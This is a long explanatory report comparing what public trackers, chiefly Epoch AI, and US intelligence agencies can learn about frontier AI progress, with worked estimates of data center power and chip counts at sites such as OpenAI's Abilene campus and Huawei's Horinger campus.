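# Tracking frontier AI progress: public data and classified intelligence

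## What public trackers and intelligence agencies can each observe

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all of it. Governments, investors and researchers want to know how fast it is advancing and who is ahead. The companies announce finished models and publicize new buildings, but they seldom publish how much computing a model took to train, and they reveal little about their unreleased models.

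Public trackers are organizations that publish estimates of what goes into AI, such as chips and buildings, or of what the resulting models can do. They rely on open-source intelligence, which means conclusions drawn from lawfully available material such as commercial satellite images, building permits, company filings and trade data. Intelligence agencies can use the same material, and they add classified collection, the information that governments gather secretly from intercepted communications, human sources, computer intrusion and their own satellites. Which of the two sees more depends a lot on the part of AI progress in question.

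### The layers of AI progress

A developer first needs chips, the specialized processors that do the arithmetic. Analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used chip from 2022) that would supply the same computing power, or "compute". The developer uses these chips, housed in data centers, for training runs, which are long calculations that turn a mass of data into a model. The quality of the model depends heavily on research ideas about how to train. The developer may sell a finished model, make it free to download, or keep it inside the company, where staff may use it every day.

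| Layer | Traces it leaves | Who can collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Company accounts, factory output, customs and licensing records | Trackers, for totals; customs officers and spies, for where particular shipments end up |
| Data centers | Buildings, cooling plant, power lines, permits | Anyone who buys satellite images; governments, with sharper ones |
| Training runs | Power use, network traffic, technical reports | The operator and its power supplier; intruders in their networks; trackers, by inference |
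| Research ideas | Papers, code, talks, job moves, private messages | Anyone, for what researchers publish; human sources and interception for the rest |
| Released models | Answers to whatever a user asks; sometimes the trained parameters | Anyone |
| Unreleased models | Staff remarks, leaks, test results that the developer chooses to publish | The developer and the testers it invites; perhaps a foreign intelligence service |

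Large AI data centers are easy to find because they use so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and a load that size needs substations and cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. It also cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a public tracker, that chips deliver about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year. If that pace holds for three years, the same amount of computing will need only about 32 megawatts, so a project of fixed size will be easier to miss. The very largest projects stay conspicuous because their owners keep adding chips.

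An observer can know that a data center exists without knowing whether its operator is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the possibility that power measurements could distinguish the two. This is promising, but an observer would need a way to take those measurements. Developers can also spread one training run over many smaller sites so that observing any single building wouldn't reveal it.

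Research ideas are even harder to observe. A better training method can improve a model as much as many additional chips would, yet it fits in a short document or one engineer's memory. American and Chinese researchers publish a lot, but companies have good reason to withhold the ideas that give them an edge.

Public trackers can observe released models very well. Anyone can test a released model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. Anyone can also run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download, on their own machines. An intelligence officer with a subscription has about the same access as a student with one. Intelligence agencies regain their advantage with unreleased models, which may run inside a company for months before the public hears of them.

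### The public trackers

The tracker with the widest coverage is Epoch AI, a nonprofit that began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine-learning models. It maintains public databases of chips, chip sales, data centers and the compute behind individual models. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines at least four benchmark scores per model into one number. In 2025 it had 21 full-time staff, raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million (Epoch AI, 2026). When it published those figures, it still needed larger donations to extend its satellite tracking to China, so its coverage of the United States was better than its coverage of China because of money as well as secrecy.

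Epoch AI says in *Making sense of AI* that it aims to explain the field "from a neutral perspective and grounded in the best possible evidence". It says that it does not lobby or recommend policies, and that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which lists donations of $70,000 or more, shows about $50 million in gifts with a stated amount. About $48 million of that came from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds a great deal of work on the risks of advanced AI. A $22.7 million grant in October 2026 makes up nearly half of the Coefficient total. Another grant, of $2.74 million in March 2026, pays for the public data center tracker.

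Epoch also sells its services to companies whose models it scores. OpenAI paid it to build FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and then a harder tier. In 2026, OpenAI also paid for an audit of the FrontierMath data and a tool to verify solutions to open problems. Google DeepMind commissioned model evaluations and a report on AI in 2030, and xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4. Epoch's clients also include the EU's AI Office, the British government and investment firms such as Bridgewater. Epoch discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

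How much this should bother a reader depends on the product. Epoch's estimates of buildings and chips rest largely on images, permits and filings that others could check, and a grantmaker with no data centers of its own funds the tracker. The benchmarks are more delicate because the client is also the one being tested. As partial protection, Epoch published only two of the 50 problems in the top tier of FrontierMath and set aside 20 as a private holdout to test whether a high score reflects skill or prior exposure to the questions. It also says it cares about full editorial independence over what it publishes. Epoch prefers to publish openly but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics, and it may leave engagements under $30,000 off its list.

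SemiAnalysis, a research firm founded by Dylan Patel, covers chips and data centers. It publishes both free and subscriber-only articles and sells detailed data and forecasts to investors and the industry. The public therefore often sees headline figures without the detailed data behind them, which paying clients receive. Artificial Analysis, also a company, publishes free comparisons of models' quality, speed and price. It makes money from business subscriptions and commissioned benchmarking, so its potential customers also include AI companies.

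METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. It is funded by donations and does not charge AI companies for its evaluations. However, it needs their cooperation to test models before release, and developers can ask it not to publish confidential details. METR is also a client of Epoch and paid for their joint benchmark of long software projects. Public trackers are therefore less independent of one another than they may appear.

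Two government bodies do similar testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. Both publish some evaluations and keep others private, particularly when the results involve weapons or hacking. CAISI also has a role in classified work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Trump administration's AI plan assigns it to work with national security agencies to look for security vulnerabilities and hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems.

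All these organizations are weakest at tracking unreleased models, though Epoch's methods are used on some models it cannot access. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Epoch that his company applies a public score-combining technique from their joint work to its own internal models. The company keeps the results private.

### Imagery, signals and human sources

Governments have lost most of their old monopoly on satellite imagery. Commercial satellites now photograph construction sites often enough for a nonprofit to tell when a roof or a row of chillers was installed. Government satellites still offer finer detail, and agencies can point them at a suspicious place without asking a vendor. Satellite images can help show whether an AI site exists, how large it is, and how quickly it is growing, and infrared images could show whether a building is giving off heat. It is harder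 to tell from imagery what a site is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that techniques for finding underground sites may not, on their own, distinguish a data center from other buried construction.

Signals intelligence covers intercepted communications, and agencies often pair it with intrusion into computer networks. The possible targets here are AI developers, their data centers and the firms that make chips. An intercepted order could show how many chips a company expects to receive, and messages between engineers could show when a training run began or that it failed. No public tracker can lawfully get either. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) does most of this work. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026 that the agency had orders to use its cyber and signals resources to track China's activities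 around the world, according to Breaking Defense's *'Hot competition': NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race* (2026). He mostly described Chinese help to Iran and Russia. He discussed AI chiefly as a tool that the NSA must master and a threat to American networks, so the speech is weak evidence about how closely the agency follows Chinese AI laboratories.

Human intelligence comes from recruited agents, defectors, and indiscreet employees. It suits questions about intentions and about knowledge that exists only in people's heads. An engineer inside a laboratory could report what an unreleased model can do, why the company dropped a line of research, or whether officials have asked for a separate secret project. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) describes recruiting and running such sources abroad as the CIA's primary work. But recruiting takes time, each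 source sees only part of a project, and a source may lie or be wrong.

Outside experts on detecting hidden AI projects tend to favor methods they can examine themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing an international agreement on AI. Six include satellite surveillance and four include human intelligence. Only two include cyber or signals intelligence, probably more because people without a clearance can say little about interception than because they think it would fail.

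### What US agencies have said about foreign AI

American officials have become more open about their interest in foreign AI since 2025. In May of that year, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told Axios that China was the CIA's top priority and that the agency wanted to help American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in AI, chips and other fields (*Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*, 2025).

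Two months later Ellis spoke at more length to The Washington Times (2025) about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the newspaper defined as AI that performs at least as well as people across all cognitive tasks. Ellis said it was "still unclear" when AGI would arrive, but that it had the potential to be a "true game changer". The newspaper described preventing technological surprise as key to the CIA's preparations. Asked what the agency was examining beyond the usual route to AGI, Ellis declined to give specifics, but said it took "a very broad look" and named its science directorate, its research labs and In-Q-Tel, the investment fund that works for the intelligence agencies.

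In the interview, Ellis admitted that the intelligence agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough. That January, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, had made the same complaint more sharply in *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, a memo to the incoming president. It argued that commercial firms and independent researchers were ahead of the agencies on topics such as Chinese chip production, and cited a SemiAnalysis article as an example. Both had something to gain from this claim, since the think tank was lobbying for reform and Ellis was defending a reorganization already under way. Still, officials don't often volunteer that their own agencies fell short, and the admission fits what the think tank found from outside.

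Since then, official statements have suggested that collection is catching up. The White House's July 2025 AI plan includes collecting intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, according to Curl's index of its policy actions. In April 2026 Ellis said that the CIA had doubled its technology-related foreign intelligence reporting. Legal Tech Monitor (2026), summarizing the speech, adds that the agency tripled its open-source reporting on emerging technology in 2025, which would mean that it was also reading more of what the public trackers read. Neither figure came with a baseline, so the totals may still be small, and a count of reports is little evidence of their accuracy.

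At an Amazon Web Services summit in June 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said emerging technologies ranked "right up there with China" as the agency's top priority. He also compared the capabilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*).

In September 2026 Ellis went further than officials usually do, arguing that the CIA needs different targets because much of the relevant information now sits in the private sector, MeriTalk reported. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a hostile commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, took Ellis to mean that the CIA may treat what Chinese companies know about AI, semiconductors and biotechnology as intelligence. It noted that The New York Times had called the remarks "rare". Beijing responded angrily in public within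 days, and CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) took its headline from that response. The remarks show what the CIA aims to collect, but not whether it has a source inside any Chinese laboratory.

The intelligence agencies' most formal public statement is the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report that the law requires them to prepare each year. In the 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and said China, the most capable competitor, aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. It credited China's progress to talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, and called advanced chips the basis of the most advanced AI research. It also warned that humans must keep control of the machines, which Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard repeated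 in her written statement to the Senate.

A regular reader of Epoch's website would learn almost nothing from the document's AI passage, which runs to about a page. It does not estimate how many chips China has, name any Chinese company or model, or say how far behind China is. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies put the number of missiles that threaten the American homeland at more than 3,000, rising to more than 16,000 by 2035, and al-Qa'ida's membership at 15,000 to 28,000. The document does not make clear whether they chose not to publish numbers on AI or had none they trusted.

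### Why official silence proves little

Every comparison between open and secret knowledge of AI is difficult because outsiders see a classified finding only when an official discloses it or somebody leaks it, and officials choose what to disclose. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinated the threat assessment, offers policymakers more "in a classified setting", while everyone else sees only the published page.

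Intelligence agencies have ordinary reasons for withholding details. A precise figure can reveal its source. If an agency published the exact number of chips in a Chinese company's warehouse, the company would start looking for the person or compromised computer that had supplied it. Agencies also need the originator's permission to pass on information from an allied service, under what intelligence agreements often call the third-party rule.

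Suppose an outsider thinks an agency is equally likely to know or not know some fact about a Chinese laboratory. Suppose also that the agency would keep quiet 95% of the time if it knew the fact, and always if it didn't. Its silence then lowers the outsider's estimate that it knows from 50% to about 49%. These figures are invented, but most other figures would lead to the same conclusion, that silence is barely evidence of what an agency knows when it would say nothing either way.

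Public intelligence reports can also omit a subject for political reasons. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared three years of threat assessments and found that the 2026 edition treated AI far more prominently than earlier ones, but had no meaningful mention of its use in election interference or disinformation. That subject had drawn much comment at the 2024 hearing, and allied governments were still warning about it the week of the 2026 report. The omission probably doesn't mean that American analysts had stopped following the issue.

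Officials' disclosures need the same caution, because officials usually have a purpose in making them, such as winning a budget, persuading an ally or justifying a trade restriction. The News International's *CIA chief John Ratcliffe backs Nvidia investigation, warning of China's AI ambitions* (2026) reports that Ratcliffe publicly welcomed congressional scrutiny of Nvidia in December 2026, amid concerns that advanced American chips had reached China. His endorsement showed his position in a political argument, but by itself it could not show how many chips the CIA had traced.

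Intelligence disclosures sometimes come with evidence. States have given satellite images and documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment as a case where such material helped. Inspectors could then investigate on site. AI has no comparable inspectorate, so outsiders mostly have to test an official's claims about a foreign laboratory against public information.

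Public trackers' mistakes are also easier to find than intelligence agencies' mistakes. If Epoch overestimates the size of a data center, critics can check the estimate and its method on Epoch's website, but the public may not learn of the same error in a classified report for decades. A list of known errors will therefore make the trackers look less accurate relative to the agencies than they are, just as a list of known findings will make the agencies look less informed than they are.

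## OpenAI's Abilene site and other large US data centers

OpenAI uses a campus of eight large buildings in Abilene, Texas, the first of several sites in its Stargate building program. Oracle owns the chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimated that the campus had 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the power that its computers can draw, and computing capacity equivalent to about 1,019,000 H100s, at a cost of $31.2 billion. On Epoch AI's list of the world's largest AI data centers, only two sites have more IT power: SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 MW) and Amazon's New Carlisle site (1,037 MW), which Anthropic uses. Epoch calculated most of these numbers from fan counts and permits, using arithmetic that anyone can repeat.

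### Finding the buildings

The search usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or somebody else's database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives several examples. Abilene was already in the group's older list of computing clusters, and The New York Times first alerted the staff to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They knew only the county, so they searched it on Google Earth, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. They sometimes find one site while looking for another, as when a search of an Ohio business park for part of Meta's Prometheus project turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites.

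From above, a data center looks a lot like a warehouse. Epoch relies on three features that together tell them apart:

- **Cooling units.** These are rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators.** They usually burn diesel and stand in a row along the side of the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually a gray slab with electrical equipment on it. In China the equipment often sits inside a building, with cables coming out.

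The cooling units matter most because operators can hardly avoid putting them outdoors. A rack of modern AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and equipment outside the building has to release it into the air.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels ten meters across, but they arrive often enough to show when builders cleared land and finished roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Epoch buys those images from commercial vendors and can also order a new photograph of a particular site.

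Permits supply much of the information missing from the pictures. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a builder normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. Companies often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, so their combined power is a rough guide to the site's peak demand. It is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less backup. Permit applications can also include blueprints, addresses and the number of planned buildings, which is useful before construction starts. But not every local government puts its permits online, and rules vary even more between countries.

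### From cooling units to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits how much computing it can do. Epoch took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from visible features: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit occupies. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

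IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power of its computers. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

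One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From those features, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document for the site lists a nominal water flow through the towers of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat. That makes 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the estimate from the photograph. The IT power must be somewhat lower, between about 175 and 210 MW if the peak PUE is 1.2. Both methods estimate the equipment's capacity, so their agreement doesn't show how much of that capacity Google uses.

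The evidence on Abilene's power capacity is messier because there is more of it. Epoch has six estimates of each building's total power, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from its models of cooling equipment and chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW, so the highest is 37% above the lowest. Epoch judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. Eight buildings at 147 MW make about 1.18 gigawatts (GW), close to the 1.2 GW planned by Crusoe, the company developing the campus. At 190 MW each, they would total about 1.5 GW. The choice of 147 MW therefore looks sensible, but Crusoe's own statements may well be among Epoch's six sources, in which case the match with its plan isn't independent support.

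Analysts must also judge when each building has started operating. Epoch's entry for March 24, 2026 describes buildings 3 and 4 as apparently complete, and a regulatory filing listed building 4 as due by then. But fewer cars were parked beside them than beside buildings 1 and 2, which suggested that they were still starting up, so Epoch counted only two buildings as operational, with 206 MW of IT power. That caution seems right, but parked cars are weak evidence of whether hundreds of megawatts of capacity are in use.

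### From megawatts to chips

Satellite images don't show the chips inside a building, so the next step depends on knowing or guessing which ones are there. Suppose a building has 100 megawatts of IT power, about as much as one building at Abilene, and is filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 chips. Supermicro, which sells a version of the rack, lists its total power as 132 kilowatts. Nvidia lists the rack's speed as 720 petaflops at 8-bit precision (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second).

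Nvidia's number is for chips using a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some of the multiplications by zero. Epoch believes most frontier training runs don't use it, so it halves the figure to 360 petaflops, or 5 per chip. SemiAnalysis also lists 5 petaflops per chip without sparsity. Epoch also divides IT power by 1.14, because some of that power goes to equipment other than the AI servers.

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
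|---|---|---|
| Power for AI servers | 100 MW ÷ 1.14 | 87.7 MW |
| Racks | 87.7 MW ÷ 132 kW | about 665 |
| Chips | 665 × 72 | about 47,900 |
| Operations per second | 47,900 × 5 × 10¹⁵ | about 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| H100-equivalents | 2.4 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | about 121,000 |

The last divisor is the speed of one H100, again without sparsity. The rough calculation is close to Epoch's own record for Abilene in March 2026, which works out at about 124,000 H100e per 100 MW.

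The result depends heavily on which chips a site uses. Epoch's figures imply about 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power at Abilene, about 790 at Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses Amazon's own chips, and fewer still at Huawei's Horinger site in China. Companies occasionally disclose which chips they have installed. Otherwise, Epoch assumes that a site holds the chips its owner was buying about three months earlier.

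A data center's buildings sometimes hint at which chips are inside. In May 2026 Epoch recorded 100,800 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips at Abilene. The new buildings had the same design as the earlier ones but slightly larger chillers, which suggested the same number of servers drawing a little more power each, and sales of the B300 were rising at the time. The inference may well be correct, but Epoch marks both the type and the number of chips as estimates in its database.

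### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For the 100 MW building, that means 71 to 140 MW, or roughly 86,000 to 169,000 H100e, even if the guess about the chips is right. There is more public information about the sites that have held the record for size, and for those Epoch expects to be within a factor of 1.3 on compute and within three months on the opening date, also 80% of the time. For other sites, it expects to be within a factor of 1.5 and six months.

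These error rates come from a small number of checks. In the only two cases where Epoch obtained a true cooling capacity, its estimates were near-perfect. In the other checks, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values, some of which were themselves estimates, such as IT power calculated from a chip count. Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so it would probably be less accurate on a new site. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

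Misreading the picture can cause larger errors. When Epoch first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the air-cooled condensers outside for evaporative cooling towers, which need a different formula, and calculated 1.5 GW. Staff caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of its size. In June 2026 Epoch's data listed the whole site at about 450,000 H100e, which would take roughly 360 MW at Abilene's ratio, so the first figure was probably at least four times too high. Staff could have missed a misidentification that inflated the estimate by only half, because the result would have looked plausible.

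Epoch's cooling model does not work for some buildings. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, so Epoch leaves this design out and relies on other evidence, such as permits. It expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power. For now the omission matters, because Amazon owns the second-largest site on the list.

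Dates can mislead too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a public change log, shows the estimate for Abilene rising from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e on October 28, 2026, and to 1,019,000 on November 1. OpenAI's computing power did not double in four days. The log labels the October change a revision and the November one "buildout progress". But Epoch had already projected in June that Abilene would reach a million H100e on November 1, and software generates the log from the database. The second jump may therefore have appeared because the forecast date arrived, not because of a new photograph.

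The June data also include an entry named "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same dates and numbers as Google's Omaha site. This leftover is embarrassing but not serious, and anyone who downloads the file can delete it.

### How much of the world's AI compute is on the list

When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated their share of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide at about 15%. The share covered by the database was 26% by the end of March 2026, and in September Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44%, across 86 sites. The estimate for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

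That interval is very wide because Epoch calculates the share by dividing the compute at the sites it knows by a total it infers from chip sales, and both numbers could be well off. The data centers missing from the list might hold between 20% and 70% of the world's AI compute.

Epoch leaves out some sites by choice, because it gives priority to the largest data centers and, with some exceptions, excludes those that opened before 2024. Other missing sites are hard to find. A site below 100 MW may attract no press coverage, and it may occupy part of an existing building with nothing unusual outside. Small sites can add up, and fifty sites of 20 to 30 MW could together match Colossus 2. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported that both companies were looking for facilities of that size because their giant projects were running late.

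The list is a good guide to the largest single site in the United States, because few buildings of that size could escape notice. But adding up its rows doesn't show how much compute OpenAI or Google has in total.

### Testing company claims against the pictures

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what the images can establish without Epoch's formulas. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had earlier helped label the pictures in Epoch's database, so where the two agree, the study isn't fully independent confirmation. It is more cautious than Epoch about megawatts and focuses more on whether companies tell the truth about construction.

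The study's main example is outside the United States, at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna is building a 100 MW data center. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and what look like the steel frames were only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised to open the data center by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

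xAI (now SpaceXAI) had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data center in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. The company began removing turbines after public complaints. By October, a satellite image showed 12, within its new limit of 15 permanent turbines. The photographs were decisive because the permit set a number and turbines are easy to count.

The Federation also used the same site to test power estimates. The local utility had disclosed that one new substation would have a capacity of 150 MW. A third substation in the images was roughly the same size, so the Federation inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW, and a statement from the utility supported this. But the study also puts Epoch's cooling-based estimates for Colossus at roughly 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. A range that wide can show that a site is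 large but not which of two large sites is ahead.

According to the study, analysts probably cannot reliably discover data centers from images alone, because many of the buildings are too generic to recognize without knowing where to look. Epoch's experience in Mississippi mostly supports this. Its staff found the Amazon buildings by eye, but only after a tip narrowed the search to one county.

The Federation also discusses an older objection by the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. They were largely right about chips, which is why Epoch brings in sales data. They seem to have been too pessimistic about power, at least for sites with visible cooling. The study adds that photographs taken before the roof goes on sometimes show foundations from which an analyst could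 work out the number of rows of racks.

### What stays hidden at a well-measured site

Even accurate measurements of a data center can leave it unclear who uses it. Epoch's database lists an AI company as a user at 71 of 96 sites, labeling each name confident, likely or speculative, and lists no user at the other 25. Cloud companies rent capacity to AI developers, and Epoch says that the arrangement for any given data center is often secret. When several companies share a site, as SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic do at Colossus 2, how they divide the capacity is usually unknown.

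The QTS site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, shows how large this gap can be. In June 2026, Epoch projected that it would become the world's largest AI data center in late 2027. The buildings were in plain view, but Epoch had not identified the owner or user of the chips. Epoch's log shows that on October 30 it listed Meta as both, marked this as speculative, and cut the projected compute from about 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

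Tenants also change. OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene after construction had begun, and Epoch now lists Microsoft as the user. Satellite images would not have shown the switch. Epoch's June data also list Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, when the site was xAI's own, apparently because the table attaches the current tenant to every past date. An estimate of Anthropic's 2024 compute based on those rows would be far too high.

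The activity inside a data center is even harder to determine. Epoch estimates capacity, and says that data centers typically use 60% to 80% of it on average. Training looks the same from above as any other work, and one site may host several unrelated jobs. Developers have also shown at smaller scales that one training run can span several campuses. The photographs don't show when a run begins, so if a building's opening date is uncertain by three months, the start of a run inside it is even more uncertain.

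Thermal images could narrow the gap a little. Epoch sometimes uses them, taken from drones, to judge whether a building is operating. The Federation suggests thermal satellites as the natural next step and cites HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 with a resolution of 3.5 meters. Such images might show that a data hall has gone from idle to busy, but they would not identify the customer.

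Most of the useful official information about these American sites is public and comes from air permits, utility announcements and tax agreements. Classified collection could in principle answer the remaining questions. Government thermal satellites might show when a building is busy. An intercepted contract or email could identify the tenant, its share of the chips and the date it takes possession. Access to the software that assigns work to the chips would reveal the most, since it could show which chips each job uses and when the job began. A human source might supply any of this, depending on their role. Epoch notes that about 3,000 people were working on the Abilene site in July 2025 and that vetting a workforce of that size is hard. A construction worker could probably describe the racks and the cooling, but only someone on the tenant's research staff would know what the model is for.

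Foreign intelligence services are more likely than American agencies to collect secretly on the Abilene site. The law restricts what the CIA and the NSA may collect inside the United States, and a federal official who wants to know who rents a building can ask the company or, with the right authority, compel an answer. A foreign service has no such option, so it has more reason to spy. Secret collection at Abilene is therefore more likely to give an advantage to Beijing than to Washington.

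## Huawei's Horinger data center and its 2025 chip output

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, owns a data center campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated that the campus had 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power, and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch had much less evidence for Horinger than for Abilene. It had no air permits listing generators, so it relied on seven high-resolution satellite images, Huawei documents, local government announcements and its own estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

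Those sales estimates conflict with an American official's statement to Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later SemiAnalysis projected 805,000. If the official's figure covered everything Huawei produced, Epoch's account of Horinger would be hard to believe, because that one campus would have taken more than half of a year's output.

### Which buildings hold AI servers

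Builders began clearing three zones of land at Horinger in October 2023, and satellite images show that villages were demolished to make room. Each zone contains nearly identical three-story buildings. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) leaves out the North zone because its buildings have so little cooling. It shows two of them from above. One has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and the other has no visible cooling equipment. AI servers need far more cooling than that, so those buildings probably hold ordinary servers.

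That left four finished buildings in the West and South zones. Epoch estimated their combined IT power at 286 MW, using the same cooling model it applies to American sites. Epoch's database lists only 170 MW because one of the four buildings had not opened and because Epoch multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. Epoch expects 216 MW once the fourth building opens. The 76% is a regional average, so Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier. If Huawei had filled every rack in the three open buildings, they would hold about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

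Epoch also used satellite images to judge whether a finished building was operating. Satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored "ghosts" in the image. Epoch saw these ghosts on Building 1 in June 2025, and in March 2026 it saw what looked like water vapor above the building's cooling towers. Building 4 also had cooling towers by then, but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch didn't count Building 4 as operational until May, when it saw ghosts on the fans and cars parked out front. Spinning fans are good evidence that the machines inside are running, but they don't show how many machines there are.

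Building 2, the fourth of the group, showed no sign of operation in August. The local government then announced that the building had completed an "acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers and so estimated that the building would open on December 22. The announcement helps date the building but does not give its power or contents, which Epoch can often get from permits and company filings for American data centers.

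### Guessing the chips

Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which link many chips together to train and run large models. To estimate which chips the servers use, Epoch assumed that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. This gave a mixture of the Ascend 910C and the older 910B for Building 1, and only the 910C for the other buildings.

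The estimate was about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation. Epoch rates a 910C at 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs contribute about 80,000 H100e and the 910Bs add a little. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

Cottier and Bye checked the estimate against Huawei's total sales. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them, which Cottier and Bye consider plausible. The check is not independent, though, because Epoch also used the sales figures to decide which chips were in the buildings.

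The pictures would look much the same if the site held different chips. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene, so the same 170 MW filled with Abilene's Nvidia chips would come to about 210,000 H100e. Epoch is probably right to assume that Huawei uses its own chips at its flagship site, since it has an obvious reason to do so. But someone with access to Huawei's inventory records could replace most of this inference with a count and also say which customers use the machines.

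### Why the gap with Colossus 2 keeps changing

Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis. They divided Horinger's 81,000 H100e by the 1,112,000 H100e that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed in August 2026. A later table in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers the ratio to 5.5%. Epoch must have added the increase after November 6, the date of the full Horinger report, because its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at the old power figure of 946 MW that day.

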